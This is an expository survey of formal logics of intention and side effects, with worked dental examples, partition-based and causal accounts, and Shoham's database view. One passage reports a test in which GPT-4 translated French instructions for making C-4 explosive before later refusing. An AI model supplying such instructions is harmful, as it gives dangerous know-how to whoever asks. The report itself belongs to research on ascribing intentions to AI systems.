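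They also reject a weaker principle, that someone who intends φ intends every sentence logically equivalent to φ. In their example, treatment reduces a patient's chance of losing his teeth from certainty to 50 per cent. By agreeing to it, he intends to save his teeth with a 50 per cent chance, but he does not intend to lose them with a 50 per cent chance. A defender of the principle could answer that he actually intends the risk to fall. "The risk falls from certainty to a half" implies "the risk is a half", but the converse doesn't hold, so on this description the example is a counterexample only to closure under one-way implication. Herzig and Lorini list closure under equivalence as a derivable property of intention, and any operator defined from Bel, Choice and F has it.

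### Side effects that rest on belief

Now let φ be "the tooth has a filling" and ψ be "the drill has hurt the patient". The first formulation of the side-effect problem used a principle that lets an agent pass from φ to ψ whenever she currently believes φ → ψ. This principle is far too strong for goals. On Monday the patient believes that her tooth has no filling. She therefore believes φ → ψ for any ψ at all, since such a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. If the principle held for goals, wanting a filling would give her every possible goal. The principle fails even under strong realism, but this shows little because the principle is so implausible. A serious test needs a belief about the future.

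Because Goal concerns what the agent will come to believe, the premise also has to concern her later beliefs. Suppose she believes that she will always believe that a filling brings pain. Under strong realism:

1. Bel_i G Bel_i(φ → ψ), by assumption.
2. Bel_i G(Bel_i φ → Bel_i ψ), because belief is closed under implication.
3. Choice_i G(Bel_i φ → Bel_i ψ), by strong realism.
4. Choice_i F Bel_i φ, because a filling is her goal.
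5. Choice_i F Bel_i ψ, because every chosen future has a moment at which she believes that she has the filling, and by line 3 she then also believes that the drill has hurt her.

According to line 5, pain is her goal. The short definition of a goal has no persistence condition, so it doesn't help to reply, as Cohen and Levesque could, that she need not keep choosing the pain.

Under Herzig and Lorini's axioms "no forgetting" and "no learning", the simpler premise that the patient believes fillings will always hurt is enough. She then also expects to go on believing it, because no event she considers possible would change her mind.

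Herzig and Lorini nevertheless list the following principle among those that are "not derivable and unwanted":

Intend_i φ ∧ G Bel_i(φ → ψ) → Intend_i ψ.

Herzig and Lorini are right that the principle they write down isn't derivable, but this depends on the order of its operators. G Bel_i(φ → ψ) describes what the patient will in fact believe. It doesn't stop her from choosing a future in which she reads about a painless drill and changes her mind, even if she never will. Bel_i G Bel_i(φ → ψ) describes what she expects to believe, and by strong realism that constrains her choices. An ordinary patient who is sure about drills satisfies both formulas. The logic therefore blocks the principle as written without protecting her from the side effect.

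Actions behave in the same way. If an agent intends α and believes that whenever she does α she does β, strong realism implies that she intends β. A patient who intends to take the last free appointment, and is certain that she will keep someone else out by taking it, thus intends to keep someone out. For Longin and Nguyen's intention with a result, the premise can be that she believes the action will lead to ψ:

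Choice_i Does_{i:α} φ ∧ Bel_i After_{i:α} ψ → Choice_i Does_{i:α} ψ.

This too is valid if we replace their weak realism with strong realism, since whatever actually results from α is among its possible results.

A model with two histories confirms the derivation for goals:

| History | What happens on Thursday | Believed possible on Monday? | Chosen on Monday? | What she believes from Thursday on |
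|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | she goes to the clinic | yes | yes | she has a filling and the drill has hurt her |
| h₂ | she stays at home | yes | no | she has no filling and no drill has hurt her |

Until Thursday, her beliefs and choices are the same on both histories. From Thursday on, she knows which history she is on and chooses only that one. The model satisfies KD45 for belief, strong realism, and introspection for choice. On both histories she always believes that if she has a filling, the drill has hurt her, so line 1 holds on Monday. On h₁, the only history she has chosen, she comes to believe that she has the filling and that the drill has hurt her, so the filling and the pain are both her goals. She does not think the pain is inevitable, since she avoids it on h₂.

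The model does not record why she chose h₁. A student might visit the clinic to find out what a drill feels like and accept the filling that comes with it. His model is the same as hers, although feeling the drill is an end for him and a side effect for her. Any definition based only on these sets of histories must give both of them the same goals.

### Deciding to bear the pain

One might accept that the patient chooses the pain but deny that it is her goal. Rozeboom (2015) supports this view in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, arguing that a fully rational agent decides to bring about the important side effects she has considered, but need not intend them.

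Rozeboom's example is a father who realises that he can't both collect his child from school and get to a job interview. He decides to go to the interview, but treats leaving the child at school as something to predict rather than decide. Rozeboom thinks that the father has not fully settled what to do, because he still hasn't accepted the main downside of going. Believing that a downside will follow isn't enough to accept it, since someone who discovers a serious downside after deciding may start to hesitate again just when she comes to believe in it.

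The philosopher Gilbert Harman holds, by contrast, that an agent should decide only on an end and the means to it, and leave side effects to her beliefs, which already include them. Rozeboom answers that a decision has to end deliberation, so it must cover the drawbacks that made the agent hesitate. An intention instead guides her later planning. The patient must accept the pain before she can settle on the visit, but afterwards she has no reason to plan for it.

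If we read Choice as decision in Rozeboom's sense, strong realism is right about the pain, and the mistake lies in the definition of Goal, which uses the same set of chosen futures for what the patient accepts and what she pursues. But Rozeboom's claim covers only features of an action that the agent has considered and takes to matter, whereas under strong realism she chooses everything she believes, including that the sun will rise.

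### Choosing a future that cannot happen

Under weak realism, we can add a third history to the model. On h₃ the patient goes to the clinic on Thursday, gets her filling and feels no pain. From then on she believes that she has a filling and that no drill has hurt her. On Monday she still believes that only h₁ and h₂ are possible, but she chooses h₁ and h₃.

The chosen and believed histories overlap in h₁, so weak realism holds. Line 1 of the derivation is still true because it concerns only the histories she believes possible. The filling is still her goal because she comes to believe that she has it on both h₁ and h₃. But on h₃ she comes to believe that she has the filling but not that she has the pain, so line 3 is false and the pain is no longer her goal. Rao and Georgeff argued in their comparison of intention logics that whether a logic can handle side effects depends on how it relates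 intention to belief. This example changes only that relation and keeps the same definition of Goal.

However, the patient now chooses a future she is certain will not happen. If choosing means deciding, she has also become more like Rozeboom's father, because she expects the pain but has not decided to bear it. Weak realism thus removes the pain from what she accepts, when it only needed to remove it from what she pursues. Bonnefon, Longin and Nguyen, in *Relation of Trust and Social Emotions*, impose no realism condition at all. The derivation fails in their logic too, but the patient can then choose h₃ alone, a future she considers impossible.

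Weak realism keeps one sensible constraint. At least one of the patient's chosen futures is also a believed one, and in that future she gets both the filling and the pain. So she can't choose never to come to believe that the drill has hurt her. She may leave the pain out of her goals, but she can't choose both the filling and a life without the pain.

She must also notice on h₃ that nothing hurt. Herzig and Lorini's version of "no forgetting" for belief shows why:

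Bel_i [a] ψ ∧ ¬Bel_i [a] ⊥ → [a] Bel_i ψ.

Suppose the filling on h₃ is the same event a as the filling on h₁. On Monday she is sure that a would hurt and thinks it may happen. If we move a to the next moment, the axiom implies that she gets up from the chair on h₃ believing that it hurt, although it didn't. Goal depends on her beliefs, so the pain becomes her goal again. To avoid this, the logic has to treat a painless filling as a separate event whose occurrence would surprise her.

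For actions, weak realism doesn't always help. Under Longin and Nguyen's axioms, an agent does α now exactly when she chooses to do α now and is capable of it. Let α be a patient taking the last appointment and β be her keeping another patient out. Suppose she chooses to do α now, believes she is capable of it, and believes that if she does α she does β.

1. She believes that she chooses α, since agents know their choices.
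2. She therefore believes that she is about to do α.
3. She therefore believes that she is about to do β.
4. She therefore believes that she has chosen β, since doing something implies choosing it.
5. She has therefore chosen β, since agents are right about their own choices.

The proof uses no realism condition, so adding impossible futures can't block it. The way to block it is to describe keeping someone out as a result of taking the appointment, not as a separate action. Their axioms don't require an agent to choose every result of her actions, so under this description weak realism again allows her to leave the result out of her choice.

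Futures that the patient considers impossible, such as h₃, don't help with logical consequences either, because they are still consistent histories. No history makes "she has had a cavity and the dentist has filled it" true and "she has had a cavity" false, so she can't choose one that does.

### What the clause ¬Bel φ removes

The clause ¬Bel_i φ keeps tautologies and present beliefs out of an agent's achievement goals. The patient already believes that she has had a cavity, so the clause also excludes having had one from her achievement goals, even if having had it filled is among them.

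Strictly speaking, achievement goals are therefore not closed under logical consequence. But they come close. If φ logically implies ψ, then

AGoal_i φ → (Bel_i ψ ∨ AGoal_i ψ).

If φ entails ψ, an agent with the achievement goal φ comes to believe both φ and ψ in every chosen future. She therefore also has ψ as an achievement goal, unless she already believes it. For example, a patient who wants a filling has the achievement goal of having a filling or a parking fine, unless she already believes she has one or the other.

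Side effects that depend on belief behave the same way. Under strong realism, given the premise Bel_i G Bel_i(φ → ψ), AGoal_i φ also implies Bel_i ψ ∨ AGoal_i ψ. On Monday, in the model with two histories, she does not yet believe that the drill has hurt her, so the pain is one of her achievement goals. The clause removes the consequences that she thinks have already come about but leaves those still to come, such as the pain of Thursday's filling.

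### Bordeaux first, Frankfurt later

Under Goal, an agent can also have two goals without having their conjunction as a goal, and it can have both a formula and its negation as goals. Both results hold because F doesn't require different goals to come true at the same time.

In Herzig and Lorini's example, someone intends to be in Bordeaux and intends to be in Frankfurt, and can carry out one intention after the other. Suppose that in every chosen future she is in Bordeaux on Wednesday and in Frankfurt on Friday, and always knows where she is. Being in each city is one of her goals, but being in both at once isn't, because she never believes that she is in both. Goal_i φ and Goal_i ψ together therefore don't imply Goal_i(φ ∧ ψ).

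It follows that Goal is not a normal operator, although it is closed under logical consequence. Since φ → (ψ → (φ ∧ ψ)) is a logical truth, ψ → (φ ∧ ψ) is a goal whenever φ is. If the second rule also held for goals, the traveller, who has both φ and ψ as goals, would have the goal φ ∧ ψ, which is to be in two cities at once.

Goal_i φ and Goal_i ¬φ can hold together for the same reason. In every chosen future she believes on Wednesday that she is in Bordeaux and on Friday that she isn't. Because of the clause ¬Bel φ, both goals can hold only while the agent is unsure whether φ is true, as with the patient who didn't know whether her name was on the waiting list.

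Khaitovich and Özgün, by contrast, want intentions both to combine and to be consistent. They acknowledge that combination is controversial, and report the objection that it pushes agents towards one huge intention covering everything they plan to do. But their logic has no operators for time, so it can't express that one intention comes true before another. With such operators, we can separate a good requirement, that an agent's goals fit into one course of events, from a bad one, that they fit into a single moment. Choice is normal, so every future the traveller has chosen contains both her stay in Bordeaux and her stay in Frankfurt. Her goals therefore meet the good requirement, which is what Bratman's demand for consistency was meant to secure.

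Adding dates lets the two goals combine again. If φ is "she is in Bordeaux on Wednesday" and ψ is "she is in Frankfurt on Friday", she can believe both on Friday, provided that she still remembers Wednesday, so their conjunction is also one of her goals. Intentions about the next step combine without dates, because each chosen world has only one next world. If she chooses to do α with result φ and to do α with result ψ, both results are true in that next world. She therefore can't choose both φ and ¬φ as results of α.

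The following table compares the definitions. "Lasting belief" means Bel_i G Bel_i(φ → ψ) in the two goal columns and Bel_i After_{i:α} ψ in the intention column.

| Principle | Goal φ | Achievement goal φ | Intention to ensure φ by doing α now | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If φ logically implies ψ, then φ brings ψ with it | valid | invalid, but fails only if she already believes ψ | valid | no |
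| If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, each brings the other | valid | valid | valid | Herzig and Lorini accept it; Khaitovich and Özgün reject it |
| ⊤ is an object of the attitude | valid | invalid | holds whenever she intends α now | no |
| φ and a present belief in φ → ψ bring ψ | invalid | invalid | invalid | no |
| φ and a lasting belief bring ψ, under strong realism | valid | invalid, but fails only if she already believes ψ | valid | no |
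| φ and a lasting belief bring ψ, under weak realism | invalid | invalid | invalid | no |
| φ and ψ together give φ ∧ ψ | invalid | invalid | valid | not if they may come true at different times; yes for Khaitovich and Özgün, whose logic has no time |
| φ excludes ¬φ | invalid | invalid | valid | not if they may come true at different times; yes for Khaitovich and Özgün |

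## 1993–2025: intention operators that block side effects

Under strong realism, a patient who chooses a filling and is sure it will hurt also chooses the pain. Rao and Georgeff avoided this with extra goal worlds in which fillings are painless. Another approach leaves her choices unchanged and adds a second condition to intention. She can then accept the pain as part of the future she chooses without intending it.

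The second condition must not exclude too much. If the patient believes that she can get a filling only by going to the clinic, she ought to intend to go. If she intends to have a filling and a crown, she ought to intend to have a filling. Most proposals since 1993 easily exclude the pain from what she intends, but many also exclude these other intentions.

### Lists of sentences

In 1993 Konolige and Pollack represented an agent's intentions explicitly, as items in a structure, instead of assuming that she intends whatever her chosen worlds have in common. She intends φ if the structure contains a sentence that is true in exactly the same possible worlds as φ. Suppose the only item in the patient's structure is "the tooth has a filling". Even if she is sure the filling will hurt, she doesn't intend the pain, because fillings are painless in some possible worlds. She also doesn't intend "the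 tooth has a filling or I get a parking fine", because that is true in some possible worlds where she gets a fine and no filling.

But she doesn't intend to go to the clinic either. And if the item were "the tooth has a filling and a crown", she wouldn't intend the filling. Further rules can restore these intentions, but then one needs a reason to choose those rules over others. Khaitovich and Özgün raise this objection to a later system by van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2007), in which rules of practical reasoning determine what follows from an intention. Because the rules are arbitrary, they can block good inferences as easily as bad ones.

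Van Linder, van der Hoek and Meyer, who also developed KARO, used awareness functions in 1996. In its simplest form, an awareness function gives the agent a set of sentences at each world. The agent has φ as a goal if φ is true in every chosen world and belongs to that set. This gives the right result for the vegan who has never heard of cysteine. He avoids it in every chosen world, but his set contains no sentence about cysteine, so avoiding it is not one of his goals.

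It doesn't work for a patient who dreads the drill, because she is thinking about the pain but doesn't intend it. Khaitovich and Özgün object that agents are often aware of side effects they don't intend, and they raise the same worry about a 1999 logic by Chen and Liu, which limits agents to sentences they have the resources to grasp. Limiting the set to what the agent is aiming at would include the filling and exclude the pain, but only because we had already decided which of the two she intends.

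### Goals in a programming language

*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, 2002) introduced a programming language called GOAL. In GOAL, a goal describes a state to bring about, as it does in the logics, whereas earlier languages for programming agents treated a goal as a plan to carry out. Each agent has two sets of sentences, a belief base and a goal base. It believes φ if φ follows from the belief base, and has the goal φ if φ is in the goal base.

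Each sentence in an agent's goal base must be consistent and must not follow from the agent's beliefs. The goal base must also contain everything that follows from any one of its members, except what the agent already believes. These rules apply to each goal separately, so an agent can have p and p → q as goals without having q as a goal, and can have the goals of being at home and being at the cinema without the goal of being in both places at once.

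The patient's belief that fillings hurt is in her belief base. That base can remove a sentence from her goals but can't add one, so the pain doesn't become a goal. For the same reason, believing she must go to the clinic doesn't give her the goal of going. A programmer can still make her go, because GOAL agents choose actions based on their beliefs and goals.

De Boer and colleagues are too optimistic about logical consequences when they conclude that their operator escapes most of the usual problems. As with Herzig and Longin's achievement goals, a patient who wants a filling normally also has the goal of getting either a filling or a parking fine. The language for beliefs and goals also has no operators for time, so an agent can't rule out a goal as permanently out of reach. A patient who is certain that fillings always hurt can still have a painless one as her goal.

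### Choosing sets of worlds

Neighbourhood semantics replaces the single set of chosen worlds with a family of sets. Choice_i φ is true at w if the set of all worlds where φ is true belongs to i's family at w. For the patient, this family may contain the set of worlds where she has a filling but not the set where the drill has hurt her. Meyer and colleagues report that Su and colleagues used a version of this semantics for linear time. This version keeps the principle that nobody believes φ while choosing ¬φ, which holds if every set in the family contains at least one world the agent believes possible.

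The drawback is that an agent may choose "φ and ψ" without choosing φ. The family can contain the set of worlds with a filling and a crown but not the larger set of worlds with a filling. Suppose that an agent who chooses φ also chooses every sentence equivalent to φ, and that choosing a conjunction means choosing both halves. If φ entails ψ, then φ is equivalent to "φ and ψ", so an agent who chooses φ also chooses "φ and ψ", and therefore ψ. The two assumptions together thus imply closure under logical consequence. Neighbourhood semantics always satisfies the first, because equivalent sentences are true in the same set of worlds, so avoiding closure requires dropping the second.

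In the dentist case, weak realism already keeps the pain out of the agent's intentions and satisfies the same principle without this drawback. Neighbourhoods are needed only to block logical consequences, such as the filling or the parking fine.

### An intention as the answer to a question

In *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* (2023), Beddor and Goldstein tried to exclude side effects from what an agent intends while keeping means. In their example, Carol intends to get drunk and believes that she has to buy alcohol first and will have a hangover afterwards. It would be irrational for her to intend to get drunk without intending to buy alcohol, but she needn't intend the hangover. If intending something is choosing it, strong realism requires her to intend both. Weak realism doesn't require her to intend either.

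Beddor and Goldstein keep strong realism and add that an intention answers the question of what to do. They model this question as a decision problem, a partition of the possible worlds into cells that don't overlap. Each cell contains the worlds where the agent takes one of the options she is deliberating about. A sentence φ fits the decision problem if the worlds where it is true make up one or more whole cells, so the option she takes settles whether φ is true. An agent intends φ if φ is true in every chosen world and fits her decision problem.

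For example, suppose someone is considering getting to the station by bus, by tram or on foot. "She takes the bus or the tram" covers exactly two cells, so she can intend it before deciding between them.

For the patient, four worlds are enough:

| World | Does she go to the clinic? | Filling? | Pain? | Believed possible? | Chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| w₂ | yes, for a check-up only | no | no | yes | no |
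| w₃ | no | no | no | yes | no |
| w₄ | yes | yes | no | no | no |

She is deciding between a filling, a check-up and staying at home, so the cells are {w₁, w₄}, {w₂} and {w₃} respectively. Her only chosen world is w₁, where she goes to the clinic, gets a filling and feels pain. "She gets a filling" is true in w₁ and w₄, which make up a whole cell, so she intends it. "She goes to the clinic" is true throughout two cells, so she intends that too. "She feels pain" is true only in w₁, which is half a cell, so she doesn't intend it.

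The impossible world w₄ has to be in the model, but unlike under weak realism, the patient doesn't have to choose it. She chooses only the painful filling, so she has accepted the pain, as Rozeboom thinks a rational agent must.

Keeping w₄ matters, however. Beddor and Goldstein allow a decision problem to divide only some of the possible worlds, and one option they mention is to divide only those the agent believes possible. But if we delete w₄, the pain and the filling are true in the same remaining world, so the patient intends both. The same thing happens whenever an agent believes that a side effect will occur if and only if she does what she intends. Beddor and Goldstein criticise the linguist Irene Heim's account for this result in the case of the bomber. To avoid it themselves, they must include some worlds that the agent has ruled out.

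### Why means are different

A partition could also leave out the means. If the patient's cells were only "filling" and "no filling", then "she goes to the clinic" would be true in all of the first cell and part of the second, so she wouldn't intend to go. Beddor and Goldstein rule this out with a causal constraint. If φ fits the decision problem and the agent believes that ψ is a necessary means to φ, then ψ must fit as well. By strong realism, the patient also goes to the clinic in every chosen world, so she intends to go.

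They justify treating means and side effects differently by noting that an agent can consider only a few things at a time. Considering whether to buy alcohol makes Carol more likely to get drunk, but considering the hangover doesn't. This explains why she may ignore the hangover, but not what happens if she thinks about it anyway. The patient probably does think about the pain before she decides to go. If the decision problem covered everything the patient deliberates about, the pain would fit it and she would intend the pain.

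Beddor and Goldstein discuss this case and offer one possible solution. Of the things the agent considers doing, we keep only those she believes will help bring about what she wants, all things considered. Two worlds then belong to the same cell if they agree on all the remaining items. For the patient, we keep the visit to the clinic and the filling, and drop the pain. For the student who goes only to feel the drill, we keep the pain and drop the filling. We can therefore distinguish these two people by their decision problems, which we could not do using sets of believed and chosen histories.

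The solution relies on the agent's beliefs about what causes what. These beliefs determine which effects are means and which are side effects, and the partition only records the result. Beddor and Goldstein present the procedure as a proof of concept and point out that other accounts of the distinction would work with the same semantics.

Beddor and Goldstein's second constraint is that an option belongs in the decision problem only if the agent believes it might be under her control. This explains why the police can intend to arrest whoever committed a murder without intending that there was a murder. But it doesn't exclude avoidable side effects such as the pain, and Beddor and Goldstein count Carol's hangover as something she controls.

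### Subject matter

With this definition, an agent can still intend a conjunction without intending its halves. If the patient's cells are "a filling and a crown" and "not both", the conjunction fits and "a filling" doesn't. Beddor and Goldstein therefore revise the account so that what has to fit is the subject matter of φ, which is itself a partition:

- The subject matter of a simple sentence has two cells, the worlds where it is true and the worlds where it is false.
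- A sentence and its negation have the same subject matter.
- The subject matter of "φ and ψ", and of "φ or ψ", consists of every non-empty overlap between a cell for φ and a cell for ψ.

A sentence now fits if each cell of its subject matter is made up of whole cells of the decision problem. The subject matter of "a filling and a crown" has four cells (both, only a filling, only a crown, neither), so the sentence fits only if the decision problem separates all four. In that case "a filling" and "a crown" fit too, and anyone who intends the conjunction also intends each conjunct.

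Separate intentions also combine, so if Ana intends to ski at Zermatt this winter and intends to ski at Chamonix this winter, she intends to do both. Beddor and Goldstein welcome this result, though Goldstein had earlier argued against it. On his earlier view, Ana might intend to ski at each of fifteen resorts but not intend to visit all fifteen, because she knows that she usually runs out of money.

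The revision also allows an agent to intend one of two logically equivalent sentences without intending the other. In one example, William III intended to avoid war with France but did not intend to avoid nuclear war, because he had no concept of it. Avoiding war entails avoiding nuclear war, so "he avoids war" is equivalent to "he avoids war and avoids nuclear war", but only the first fits his decision problem.

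This sometimes makes too much depend on wording. If we treat "The dentist fills her cavity" as a simple sentence, it can fit the patient's decision problem, but "She has had a cavity and the dentist fills it" can't, because whether she has had a cavity isn't up to her. Yet she would hardly say that she intended one and not the other.

### Separating sentences that are true together

Khaitovich and Özgün object that subject matters still don't distinguish enough intentions. If two simple sentences are true in the same worlds, they have the same subject matter, so an agent who intends one intends the other. Khaitovich and Özgün use two of their examples to argue that this is wrong, and explain both by the agent's lack of control.

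One is the dental patient who is certain to lose his teeth without treatment, and who intends to save them with a 50 per cent chance but not to lose them with a 50 per cent chance. Khaitovich and Özgün say that he controls the reduction in the risk but not the fact that half of it remains. Whether this works depends on whether "50 per cent" means exactly or at least that much:

| Sentence | If he has the treatment | If he refuses it |
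|---|---|---|
| The chance of keeping his teeth is exactly 50 per cent | true | false |
| The chance of losing them is exactly 50 per cent | true | false |
| The chance of keeping them is at least 50 per cent | true | false |
| The chance of losing them is at least 50 per cent | true | true |

If both sentences mean "exactly", they are equivalent, but he controls both, since each is true only if he agrees to the treatment. If both mean "at least", he controls only the first, but they aren't equivalent, because their truth values differ if he refuses. So neither reading gives two equivalent sentences of which he controls only one.

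In the other example, a citizen of a monarchy intends to pay her taxes. She knows the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, but plausibly she doesn't intend her money to pay for them. However, "her taxes are paid" and "her taxes pay for ceremonies" are equivalent only in worlds where the monarch keeps to this custom. If the model includes a world where he builds a bridge instead, the ceremonies no longer fit her decision problem, and Beddor and Goldstein get the right answer.

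Control doesn't separate these sentences either, if it means being able to make something true or false. The citizen can keep her money out of the ceremonies by not paying. More generally, if two sentences are true in exactly the same worlds, whatever makes one of them true or false does the same to the other. Khaitovich and Özgün could use the accounts they mention in which control depends on explanation. The citizen's decision explains why her taxes are paid, while the monarch's custom is a large part of why they go to ceremonies. This distinguishes the two sentences, but the argument then relies on a notion of explanation that Khaitovich and Özgün leave undeveloped.

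A third example concerns a clerk at a railway station. A customer asks for a ticket for train (2;13), where the first number gives the platform and the second the hour of departure. The clerk picks it out of a pile with one ticket for each train. The clerk knows that the train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but intends only to hand over the right ticket. If the clerk's decision problem has a cell for every ticket in the pile, "the customer gets a ticket for platform 2" is made up of whole cells, so Beddor and Goldstein must count it as intended. They could reply that the clerk isn't seriously deliberating about the other tickets. If the only cells are "ticket (2;13)" and "not that ticket", the platform proposition covers only part of the second cell, so it doesn't count as intended. The example is convincing only if the clerk is choosing among all the tickets without caring about platforms.

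A better argument for distinguishing between equivalent sentences needs no examples about control. Khaitovich and Özgün accept that intending a conjunction means intending both halves, but they deny that intention is closed under logical consequence. The proof given for neighbourhoods shows that anyone who holds both views must reject closure under logical equivalence. The example of William III supports the same conclusion, because the two descriptions of his aim differ by a concept he lacks.

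### Problems without partitions

An operator that can distinguish equivalent sentences is called hyperintensional. To obtain one, Khaitovich and Özgün treat decision problems as basic objects with no internal structure instead of identifying them with partitions. Any two problems a and b have a fusion a ⊕ b, which is the problem of solving both, and a is part of b if a ⊕ b = b. A function s assigns to each simple sentence the set of problems it would help to solve. If a sentence helps to solve a problem, it also helps to solve every problem of which that one is a part.

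For complex sentences, the rules for s reduce to a simple test: φ helps to solve a problem if every simple sentence in φ does. The agent faces one problem f(w) at each world w, and the truth condition is:

- Intend φ is true at w if φ is true in every chosen world and φ helps to solve f(w).

Their proof that equivalence fails requires only one world, which is also the chosen one. In it, p is "her taxes are paid", q is "her taxes pay for ceremonies", and both are true. There are two problems, a and b, and their fusion. p helps to solve a and the fusion, and q helps to solve b and the fusion. If the citizen faces a, she intends p but not q, although p and q are true in all the same worlds.

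The axioms use a box, ⊞φ, which means that φ is true in every world of the model and obeys the usual laws of necessity. They also use an abbreviation. For any φ, let φ̄ be the conjunction of "p or not p" for each simple sentence p that occurs in φ. Since φ̄ is always true, the agent intends φ̄ exactly when φ helps to solve her problem. The axioms for intention are:

- Intend ⊤
- Intend φ → Intend φ̄
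- Intend φ → ¬Intend ¬φ
- (Intend φ ∧ Intend ψ) ↔ Intend(φ ∧ ψ)
- ⊞(ψ → φ) → ((Intend ψ ∧ Intend φ̄) → Intend φ)

The last axiom is the restricted form of closure. An agent intends a necessary consequence of what she intends if that consequence also bears on her problem. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that the axioms are sound and strongly complete, so a sentence can be derived from a set of premises exactly when it follows from them in every model of the logic.

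The first two axioms conflict with the control constraint that motivated the logic. The first implies that everyone intends ⊤, and the second implies that a patient who intends to have a filling also intends that she has a filling or doesn't. Nobody controls whether these are true. Beddor and Goldstein face the same problem, because a tautology is true in every cell and so fits whenever its subject matter does.

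In the dentist case, the patient doesn't intend the pain as long as it has no bearing on her problem. But if her problem includes the pain because she has been worrying about it, and fillings hurt in every world of the model, then by the last axiom she intends it. The logic also provides less assurance than before that an agent who intends an end intends the means. It has neither a belief operator nor a causal constraint, so the patient can intend the filling without intending to go to the clinic, even if going is the only way to get one.

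The system is also closer to an awareness logic than its vocabulary suggests. Each world has a set of simple sentences that help to solve the agent's problem. She intends φ if φ is true in every chosen world and every simple sentence in φ belongs to that set. Assigning such a set to each world is what an awareness function does, and Khaitovich and Özgün's completeness proof uses sets of simple sentences as the problems. Reading the set as "what bears on her problem" is more plausible than reading it as "what she is aware of", but the logic doesn't explain why the filling is in the set and the pain isn't.

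### The outcomes that are reasons for acting

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give a definition that does explain this. They want to ascribe intentions to machine-learning systems, and they work with causal models instead of a logic of belief and choice. Such a model is a diagram of variables in which arrows show what influences what. One variable is the agent's decision, some represent chance, and others measure how much she values the result. To find out what she intends, we compare what she did with something else she could have done:

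- An agent intends to cause an outcome by her action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good for her.

In one example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. They note that this matches what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also covers side effects that are almost certain.

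Suppose the patient values a filling at 10 and the pain of the drill at −3. Going to the clinic is then worth 7. Staying at home is worth 0, but we can ask what it would be worth if some of the outcomes were guaranteed:

| Guaranteed although she stays at home | Value of staying | As good as going? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | no |
| the filling | 10 | yes |
| the pain | −3 | no |
| the dentist drills the tooth, which brings both | 7 | yes |

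She intends the filling and the drilling, which is a means to it, but not the pain that the drilling causes. The definition thus separates means from side effects without a special constraint. The student who wants to feel the drill intends the pain but not the filling, because he places a positive value on the pain and none on the filling.

The definition also supplies the causal link missing from Cohen and Levesque's theory. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, her decision is a cause of it in her own model of the world. If she believes that the sun will rise whatever she does, she can't make breakfast with the intention of causing the sunrise. The definition therefore implies that we intend only what we believe we can influence, which Beddor and Goldstein had to assume.

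They also prove that an agent intends an outcome only if it lies on a path of arrows from her decision to something she values. In the tax example, the citizen's decision results in both the payment and the ceremonies, which always occur together. But if she only cares about staying out of trouble with the law, the payment lies on a path to what she values and the ceremonies don't, so she doesn't intend the ceremonies.

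Agents often act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, look good and pay less tax, but she would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make keeping her money at least as good as giving. Alice intends every outcome in that set. They apply the guarantee only in particular random circumstances, so that she doesn't intend a result that luck would have brought about anyway.

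The requirement that no smaller set be enough can make an agent's intentions depend on things that shouldn't affect them, such as how much the dentist's drill hurts. Suppose the patient also enjoys talking to her dentist, which is worth 2 to her. Going is now worth 9, and staying at home with a guaranteed filling is worth 10, so the filling is enough and she doesn't intend the conversation. If an anaesthetic dulls the pain so that it counts for only 1 against going, going is worth 11. The filling alone is no longer enough, but the filling and the conversation together are worth 12, so she now intends both. The pain makes a difference because staying at home spares her from it, and if the pain is bad enough, avoiding it makes up for missing the conversation.

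Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, for systems whose values and beliefs we don't know. In this version, an agent intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They tried this on the language model GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

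In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or that the new wording may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Stating in the prompt that an outcome is already guaranteed also changes other parts of the situation, so a change in behaviour does not necessarily show that the model intended that outcome.

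Their definition covers only the intention with which an agent acts. They set aside intentions for the future, so it doesn't apply to a patient who decides on Monday to see the dentist on Thursday and has done nothing about it yet.

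## 2009–2026: intentions as dated actions, and how they are revised

A patient who decides on Monday to see the dentist on Thursday has an intention with a date. The formula Choice_i F Does_{i:α} ⊤ leaves out the date, and a persistent goal records only what she keeps aiming at. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) shows why the date matters with the example of a household robot told to cook dinner for seven o'clock. The shop closes at five, so the robot sets off at the last possible moment, but an open bridge delays it and it arrives minutes too late. The robot stayed committed to its goal throughout but had not committed to a time for the shopping.

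In *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective*, Shoham (2009) proposed storing intentions in a database, like entries in a calendar. Each intention is a pair (a, t), meaning action a at time t. A planner, whose workings Shoham leaves open, adds intentions to this database and beliefs to another. The theory concerns how to keep the two databases consistent. Shoham later developed the idea into a calendar application, Timeful, which Google bought in 2015.

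Van Zee and Doder, in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions*, list his conditions:

- The agent's beliefs are consistent.
- She intends at most one action for any given time.
- If she intends two actions in immediate succession, the results of the earlier one don't conflict with the preconditions of the later one.
- If she intends an action, she doesn't believe that its preconditions fail.
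- If she intends an action, she believes that its results will hold.

The last two conditions treat preconditions and results differently. A patient who intends to go to the clinic on Thursday must believe that she will get there. She doesn't have to believe that a taxi will be free, but she must not believe that none will be. Shoham treats them differently because planners commit to actions before working out how to make them possible.

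### Beliefs that assume the plan

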